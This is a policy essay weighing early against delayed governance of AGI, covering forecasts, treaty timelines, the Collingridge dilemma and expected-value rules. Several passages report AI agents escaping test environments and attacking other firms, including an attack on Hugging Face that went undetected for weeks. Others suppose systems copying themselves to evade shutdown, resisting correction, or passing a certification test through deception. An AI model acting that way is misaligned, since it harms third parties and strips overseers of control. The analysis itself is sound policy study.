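Glenn supported the third premise by arguing that the "initial conditions" of AGI, such as its values and off-switches, would determine whether superintelligence later benefited humanity. In one of his scenarios, governments hastily put together a treaty only after several countries, companies and criminal groups already have AGIs, and the treaty has no enforcement powers.

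Glenn's estimates later changed substantially. In *Future of AGI* (2025), he expected AGI within perhaps five years and set a target of three years for new institutions, beneath which he quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton: "This may be impossible, but we have to try." If his original estimate for a treaty still held, one begun in 2025 would arrive at least five years after AGI. As AGI forecasts get shorter, the argument increasingly depends on building institutions faster than Glenn once thought likely.

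### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts for AGI published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, give some of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the latest date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is much closer to the early end, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts, including one from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

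| Forecaster | When in 2026 | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | October | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
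| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Expert panel | April–May | AI better than the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median) |

Definitions explain only part of the spread. The white-collar milestone of Lifland and colleagues requires AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is stricter than the panel's definition, yet they expect AI to reach it decades sooner. The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Lee doubts that anyone will be able to score "AGI 2027" a year later, because the *State of AI Report* does not define the term. The report did grade its own ten predictions from the year before, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

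Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this they calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Their methods still give dates more than a year apart. The full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for the automated researcher, while extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

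A forecast that relies so much on one study also shares its uncertainties. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. Naam, who doubts the fast forecasts, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express.

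In the data Naam cites from inside the companies, AI models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments he made, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark give a figure about 33 times OpenAI's. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if time horizons double every four months, so it alone would move an AGI forecast only from 2027 to about 2029. Naam also claims that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, which would delay AGI much more if he is right.

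Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. These results are a reason to put less weight on the 2050 median, especially as the panel answered before the summer's incidents and METR's study. But 18 months of progress is a weak test of a forecast about AGI, and Todd was also scoring his own predictions.

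Company leaders have reasons to name early dates. Hassabis acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. As recently as December 2025, he had said AGI might be five to ten years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds none especially reliable, though it places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion. That is enough to support the first premise, which is only that AGI *may* come soon, but not to justify planning around a particular year.

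### How long institutions take

Glenn's figure of ten or twenty years is about right for some treaties and far too long for others. The intervals in the table below run from the first serious proposal to entry into force.

| Agreement or law | First proposal | Entry into force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech | July 1957 | 3.6 years |
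| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958, Irish draft resolution at the UN | March 1970 | 11.4 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968, disarmament talks in Geneva take up the subject | April 1997 | About 29 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983, Nordic proposal to control ozone-depleting chemicals | January 1989 | 5–6 years |
| EU AI Act | April 2021, European Commission's proposal | August 2024 | 3.3 years |

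The intervals depend heavily on which proposal is counted as the first. The United States had already proposed an international atomic authority in 1946, and counting from then makes the IAEA's interval 11 years. Counting from 1980, when a working group on chemical weapons began, would cut the Chemical Weapons Convention's interval to 17 years. All five are also successes, and a list that included failures would look worse. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

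An institution may still be unable to act when its founding treaty or law enters into force. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards system in 1961, more than seven years after Eisenhower's speech. The European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models only from August 2026, 5.3 years after it proposed the law, and the duties on high-risk systems will have taken 6.6 years to apply. Dangerous technology can also spread during such delays. France and China both tested their first nuclear weapons between the Irish proposal for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty's entry into force.

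Institutions with fewer powers can start much sooner. World leaders promised the UN's scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and it published its preliminary report 22 months later. Unfinished institutions can also be useful. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose models, but legislators were still working on the bill when ChatGPT appeared, and they added one. If they had started from nothing in 2023, the chapter would probably have come later. The Vienna Convention gave states a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which followed two years later. These two cases are some of the best evidence for starting early, because people began before they knew exactly what they would need.

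The benefit of starting early depends on when AGI arrives, though. Suppose a treaty body takes five years to build. If work starts in January 2027, the body will be ready in January 2032. If governments wait three years, it will be ready in January 2035. The early start matters most if AGI arrives between those dates. On the forecasts of Hassabis and of Lifland and colleagues, AGI arrives before either date. If it arrives in 2050, the body will be ready years in advance even with the later start.

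The case for beginning a full treaty now is therefore strongest for someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s. No forecast in the table has that as its central date, but one with a median of 2050 can still give it a substantial probability. A body that takes two years to set up would be ready in January 2029 if work started now, or in 2032 after the same delay, so it could still help if AGI arrives on the later of Hassabis's dates. People with the shortest forecasts have good reason to want small, quick institutions, or more time. Lifland and colleagues ask for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

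These examples are based on the assumption that institutions must be in place before AGI arrives, which may be wrong. The worst dangers could come years after the first AGI, and an institution built in the meantime could still deal with them. Such dangers could also arise before AGI, a possibility included in the threshold calculation in Section 4.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made a more general form of this argument long before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them.

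Collingridge argued that people seldom have both the power to change a technology and enough knowledge of its effects to justify changing it. Early on, they can change it but know too little. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation* (2012) includes a shorter version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

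His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or leaded petrol. Seventy years later the harms were obvious, but so many other things depended on cars that change was difficult.

Henry Kissinger described much the same problem in statecraft. He thought leaders know least when they are most free to act, and that by the time they know enough, "the scope for action has often disappeared". Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, the chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted him in 2021 to argue for big decisions "now to accelerate AI innovation" and to defend against malign uses of AI. They were arguing for a race, while Glenn was arguing for a treaty, so the dilemma is a reason to worry about delay but cannot settle what to do early.

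Collingridge's dilemma doesn't by itself favour early control, because ignorance about a technology's effects is half of the problem. His own remedy was to make "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does little damage and is easy to put right. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with his arguments. The neglected remedies they list include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic.

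For AGI, this approach favours institutions whose rules are easy to revise. A framework convention with separate protocols fits fairly well, as does a safety directive with an expiry date, but an agency that needs every member to ratify a new definition of AGI does not. As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones because he thought they left more options open. That preference conflicts with the needs of inspectors, since frontier AI's dependence on very large data centres makes it harder to redirect but much easier to monitor.

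Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can estimate how much is needed while a technology is new. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. He also rejects the choice between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, because he thinks most technologies are somewhere in between. People could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of the first cars, because they had decades of experience with something similar.

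As of late 2026, developers know from experience that AI agents can break out of test environments and attack other companies, but they don't know how a much more capable system would behave. This knowledge is enough to justify incident reports and outside testing, but probably not enough to design a permanent world regulator. Early rules can also reach too far. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, finds examples of this in the first attempts to regulate cyberspace.

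### Which harms could become permanent

Experience since Collingridge wrote suggests that late control often succeeds, even though he thought it was difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. As an industry grew, its harms became harder to deny, and engineers showed that controls could work at moderate cost.

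The article adds that catching up counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Glenn's third premise is that AGI may cause sudden or irreversible harm before institutions catch up, which is much more plausible for some harms than for others.

Loss of control is the clearest candidate for an irreversible harm. Glenn warns that if self-improving systems become part of a society's infrastructure, people may be unable to restore reliable oversight. A system that had copied itself to computers in many countries could be almost impossible to switch off. Fines and lawsuits would then come too late, and only an institution able to stop a project beforehand would help. But the losses of control that developers have disclosed so far were temporary. The claim that a later one could be permanent comes from reasoning about more capable systems, and people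 disagree about how likely those systems are to resist correction.

Only other people could undo a seizure of power, and a ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have less to fear from them. Such a regime might last a very long time without being permanent, since rulers also lose wars and fall out with their allies. An institution built before AGI could make a seizure harder or easier, depending on how it divided control of the most capable systems.

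Entrenched commercial interests are the best documented of these harms and the easiest to reverse. AI companies have customers, investors and employees who lose money when a rule delays a product. California's legislators weakened both SB 53 and SB 813 before passing them. This is Collingridge's late stage, and general-purpose AI has partly reached it. But companies' interests can change. OpenAI fought California's AI law and later asked the state to toughen it. A government that waits will probably face stronger opposition and pay more for the same rule, but the history of pollution control suggests that it can still pass one.

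*Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes risks that societies handle badly, including those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people and politicians respond, and those involving diffuse, poorly defined capabilities. AGI fits all of these descriptions. In one respect it resembles the article's more hopeful cases, civil aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of technically competent organisations run the dangerous systems and have built precautions into their equipment, training and routines. The comparison holds only while frontier AI stays expensive enough for a few companies to dominate it.

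### A rule for deciding

The premises can be combined in a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives before an institution begun later would be ready, D the loss from a badly governed transition, e the share of that loss that an institution begun now would avert, and C the cost of acting early. Acting early is worthwhile if

q × e × D > C.

Suppose q is 0.3, e is 0.1, D is 100 and C is 2. Acting early then saves an expected 3, which is more than C. If the institution would avert only 5% of the loss, the expected saving falls to 1.5 and waiting is better. The break-even value of e is 2/(0.3 × 100), or about 6.7%. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

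| Case | q | e | D | C | q × e × D | Act early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly effective institution | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Less effective institution | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| AGI comes so soon that even an early start is usually too late | 0.9 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| Cheap body that only collects incident reports | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Institution that makes matters worse | 0.3 | −0.05 | 100 | 2 | −1.5 | No |

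The third case shows why forecasting an earlier arrival of AGI does not always strengthen the argument. A high q strengthens it only if the early institution would be ready in time, and e has to account for the chance that it would not.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to expect that acting early will usually be better than waiting. It argues that in complex systems, losses from delay often multiply while those from early intervention often only add up, so delay can be orders of magnitude worse. It concludes that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information. The argument is persuasive for measures like its example, adding guardrails after interim safety tests, but less so for a ban on frontier training, because lost medical and scientific progress can also compound.

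Disagreements about early action are mostly about e, though they often appear to be about dates. Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years and still argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better. "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation," he said, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That is, he thinks a badly designed early institution would have a negative e. He has a stake in how AI is regulated, but such an institution could indeed do harm. For example, a certification test that a deceptive model could pass would give false assurance, and a treaty that only cautious countries obeyed could help the least cautious country win.

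The size of D cannot settle the matter either, because a large D magnifies harm as well as benefit. Someone who believes that AGI could kill everyone might put D at 100,000 instead of 100, and then an institution that averted even 0.01% of the loss would pass the test. The same reasoning would count just as strongly against an institution that made the outcome 0.01% worse, and nobody can estimate the effect of an untried institution to within 0.01%.

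Evidence about e is thin, and it favours modest institutions over grand ones. Five days after METR disputed Anthropic's August report, Anthropic stated that it had met its research threshold. METR's review may not have caused the statement, but a few people with good access had at least made the company's earlier position hard to maintain. California's SB 53, a much larger effort, was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it arguably didn't require a report of the attack. No AGI treaty or agency exists, so estimates of e for these rest on analogies with nuclear weapons, aircraft and the ozone layer.

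The rule also leaves out what governments might learn by waiting. A better understanding of AGI could raise e for an institution begun later, so someone who expects to learn a lot soon should demand more than a narrow margin before acting now.

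## The case for waiting

Waiting is valuable when a regulator expects to learn something in time to use it. Suppose a regulator must choose between two designs for a rule on general AI, and only one of them will work. The right design is worth 10. The wrong one is worth −4, because companies pay to comply with it and the public gets false assurance. Having no rule is worth 0. If the regulator can't tell which design is right, choosing now is worth

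0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

A regulator that waits one period learns which design is right, but the danger may arrive first. Having the right design in time is worth 10, and being late is worth 0. With a 30% chance of being late, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than the 3 from acting now. With an 80% chance, waiting is worth only 2, so acting now is better. The break-even point is 70%.

| Case | Chance of choosing correctly now | Chance of choosing correctly later | Chance of being late | Act now | Wait |
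|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger probably distant | 50% | 100% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Danger probably close | 50% | 100% | 80% | 3 | 2 |
| Regulator already fairly sure | 80% | 100% | 30% | 7.2 | 7 |
| Waiting teaches little | 50% | 55% | 30% | 3 | 2.6 |

The numbers are invented, but the possibility of learning little by waiting is a real worry for AI. Companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, and METR could study the pace of research at Anthropic only because Anthropic let METR's staff in. A government that waited without requiring companies to share any information might end up knowing little more than when it started.

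### Early rules and the wrong target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known advocates of waiting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight Institute, they warn that regulation can fix categories too early. For example, a law that classes all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk may treat a program that reads scanned forms much like one that decides who gets hired. A law that recognises only "automated" and "not automated" decisions gives companies no reason to invent better kinds of human oversight that fall between the two.

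AI rules have missed their targets. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lawfare expected this to give the government "much-needed insight" into the most advanced systems. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, one of the "reasoning" models that such thresholds missed, as Ball complained. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of techniques, and legislators had to change that definition and add a chapter on general-purpose models.

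A fixed threshold that applies only to a few very large companies today may also soon apply to small companies that cannot afford to comply. Ball expects any expensive AI ability to cost about a tenth as much within 12 months, because algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper.

But these mistakes did little lasting damage. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 as part of a change of policy, not because of the threshold. California then used the same number in SB 53 but also counted later training. When a reporting threshold is wrong, a government misses some reports or reads some it doesn't need. A wrong limit on training could stop useful work or let a dangerous model through, so the case for waiting is much stronger for bans than for reporting duties.

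Not all early rules for digital technology have lasted. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026). Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The ESIGN Act of 2000, by contrast, settled a legal question without trying to keep a technology from spreading. It made electronic signatures and records legally valid in the United States and is still in force.

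But the ESIGN Act helped people use something harmless, so its success doesn't show that early restraints on something dangerous will last. The Montreal Protocol is a closer comparison. It has successfully restrained makers of ozone-depleting chemicals since 1987, but Cihon and colleagues note that it also encouraged a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a correction.

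### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that governments have more time than forecasts of AGI suggest. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as an important technology, but one comparable to electricity or the internet. They restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter of the same name. Developers build a model and turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, which a more capable model does not remove. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In his slides on the essay, which share its title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

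If benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, ordinary institutions have many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people might not recognize AGI even after someone had built it. This objection does not apply to rules based on particular abilities. The two researchers were themselves planning to turn their test of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for such abilities.

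"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More study would not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way. This distinction supports waiting, because it makes little sense to build a world regulator for a danger that research might soon rule out. For the same reason, the paper questions calculations that multiply a guessed probability by a guessed loss, as the two-period example does. It favors policies that help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

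The economic evidence up to the spring of 2026 was fairly consistent with their view. Unemployment was below 5% and growth was average. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted their reply in May, accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly. But he thought the dangers in hacking and biology might justify extraordinary government action.

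In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change how it works. They rely instead on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. They point out that automated tools anyone could download have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Defenders gained from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk for a time.

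The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account badly. Their 2025 essay imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. OpenAI's agents did something similar while still in testing, but the company's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until weeks after they first reached the internet. OpenAI then tightened its controls, and the damage was limited, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the harm came from development, and they had endorsed regulators' emphasis on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

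They also wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that recursively improves itself. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast makes that judgment less secure, though the speedup doesn't mean that the research can yet run without people. Even if AI could recursively improve itself, they don't expect the result to be superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the system.

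### Attention to AGI and present harms

Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Other critics fear that talk of AGI will crowd out those laws. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects similar views. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and David Thorstad argues that it lets companies look responsible while they neglect the harms they cause.

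The best test of this claim concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people's belief that AI could cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale after they read the existential-risk headlines. Their belief that it could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

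One result did suggest that doomsday headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. All three experiments measured what people think just after reading a few headlines, so they cannot show whether a ministry moved staff or a foundation moved grants.

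Evidence from the press and legislatures supports the same conclusion, though none of it is experimental. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk made up a small part of AI coverage in news media across 27 countries. *Examining Popular Arguments* notes that Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk while signing several against deepfakes, and that Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. According to Glenn, concern about present harms left little room for AGI on the UN's scientific panel.

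AI's promised benefits may draw more attention away from present harms than AGI does. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, found that 83% of states discussed the benefits of AI in government services but only 58% discussed the risks. The study did not compare attention to AGI with attention to present harms, so it cannot refute critics who blame AGI for the distraction, but it suggests that the cause could lie elsewhere.

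The critics' strongest example comes from Europe. The Commission can now enforce its rules on the most powerful models, while job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's high-risk protections. This looks like displacement, but the Commission justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards, not to a need to concentrate on AGI. The evidence on funding is the weakest. *Examining Popular Arguments* cites continued funding for AI ethics organisations, which shows that donors did not abandon them, but not how much they would have received if nobody had worried about AGI.

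People who want rules for AGI have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, but that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Power for large companies or the state

Ball describes how an AI regulator could end up serving the wrong people. He draws on public choice economics, which treats a regulatory agency as a group of people with their own interests. Officials who know less than the companies they supervise tend to defer to them, often without corruption. But Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. He worries at least as much that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, could press a single AI regulator to protect their livelihoods,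 for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review whatever an AI produces. He wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about controls that deliberately keep powerful AI in few hands. Such controls would worsen the monoculture problem from Section 3, which they compare to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the approved companies could study the best models closely. Enforcement would also have to become harsher as training became cheaper. They ask anyone who proposes such controls to specify the limit in advance, whether that is licences for new models, a ban on open-weight models, or restrictions on where AI researchers may travel.

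Their May 2026 essay gives three marks of an "extraordinary" measure: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who did not cause them, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 53 is fairly ordinary by this standard, since an elected legislature passed it and it mainly requires plans and reports. MIRI's draft treaty clearly has the first two marks, although states would still have to ratify it. An emergency decree that halted all frontier training would have all three.

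A world body would have more power to misuse. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and point out that lobbyists can focus their efforts on a single institution. But several institutions can also favour the powerful, who can afford to send people to every meeting.

Power would also be concentrated without regulation. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they reached that position with hardly any AI rules to protect them. Legislators can also exempt small companies from requirements, as California did in SB 53. Requiring a licence to train models is more likely to concentrate power, because whoever grants the licences decides who may compete.

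The fear of state power is harder to answer, because an authority able to stop a dangerous project could also stop a harmless one that belonged to a political opponent. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) describes Ball himself as torn between a strong case against regulating AI broadly in advance and dangers in hacking and biology that are hard to dismiss.

### Restraint and the lead

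Some opponents of restraint agree that AI is extraordinarily dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so powerful that the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their means of attack. The Trump administration's rejection of global controls reflects a similar concern for the American lead.

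How much of its lead a country would lose depends on the measure it adopts. A six-month pause that nobody else joins would use up all of a six-month lead. A pre-release test that takes ten business days, as METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 did, would use up at most about 8% of it, and less if the company can do other work in the meantime. A reporting duty would take almost no time.

Leading in AI models may also matter less than governments think. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who wants the United States to concentrate on spreading AI through its economy instead of winning a race to AGI. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most accidents from a country's careless use of AI harm that country, so each has a reason to regulate AI whatever its rivals do. They compare AI to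 nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race.

But they leave military AI and cyberattacks on other countries out of this comparison, which are what people who worry about the lead fear most. Their answer works well for hospitals and banks but poorly for armies. The argument about the lead remains strong against a halt by one country, but it is much weaker against a mutual halt with inspections, because the rival would stop too.

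### Measures that both sides could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor favour "no regret" policies much like those in Section 4, including early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. *Radical Optionality* also favours building government capacity now, but starts from the possibility that AI as important as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar proposal from RAND for the United States to spend money now to keep its options open.

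Being able to change course alters the two-period example. Suppose the regulator acts now but can switch to the other design after one period at a cost of 2. With a 30% chance that the danger comes first, acting now is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4) = 7.2,

slightly more than the 7 from waiting. If switching costs more than about 2.6, waiting wins again. Cheap revision therefore matters almost as much as a good first choice.

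| Measure | Wrong target | AGI undefined or slow to spread | Present harms neglected | Power concentrated | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Mostly answered | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Scheduled review | Mostly answered | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Reporting duty | Partly | Mostly answered | Partly | Mostly answered | Mostly answered |
| Expertise in government | Partly | Mostly answered | Partly | Partly | Mostly answered |
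| Treaty drafted but not in force | Partly | No | No | No | Mostly answered |

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. It limits how long a mistake or an emergency power can last, but it gives companies a chance to lobby at each renewal, and the law may lapse just as the danger grows. The term has to be short because, if AI time horizons double every four months, they double 15 times during a five-year law and six times during a two-year one.

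A law stays in force while it is under review. SB 53, for example, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Legislators can ignore the advice or act on it within months. Treaties are harder to revise. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. A review clause in a treaty that includes nearly every country might therefore be of little use for governing technology that changes every few months.

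Reporting duties do the most to make waiting worthwhile because they produce the knowledge regulators are waiting for. They require no definition of AGI and hardly slow anyone down. If they cover discrimination and fraud as well as loss of control, they also help people AI is already harming. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours of incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a report does not stop a dangerous project, and the law still needs a good definition of an incident, which was its weakness in the Hugging Face case.

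Expert officials depend less on what companies tell them, which reduces the risk of regulatory capture, though greater competence also makes the state more powerful. The usual obstacle to building this expertise is money. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US controls on chip exports. The controls have often had support from both parties, yet Congress has underfunded the bureau, and its computer systems are outdated. Ball accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience also needs competent government, and that the US federal government is not known for coordinating this kind of work well.

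Draft treaties deal best with the fear of losing the lead. Negotiators could agree on a text now and let it take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it, so that neither would hold back alone. But such a condition gives every required state a veto. Vetoes of this kind have held up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 44 listed states must all ratify. A draft can also go out of date before it takes effect, particularly if it limits training compute. Governments could keep it useful by regularly revising any numerical limits and rehearsing the inspections at a few volunteer data centres.
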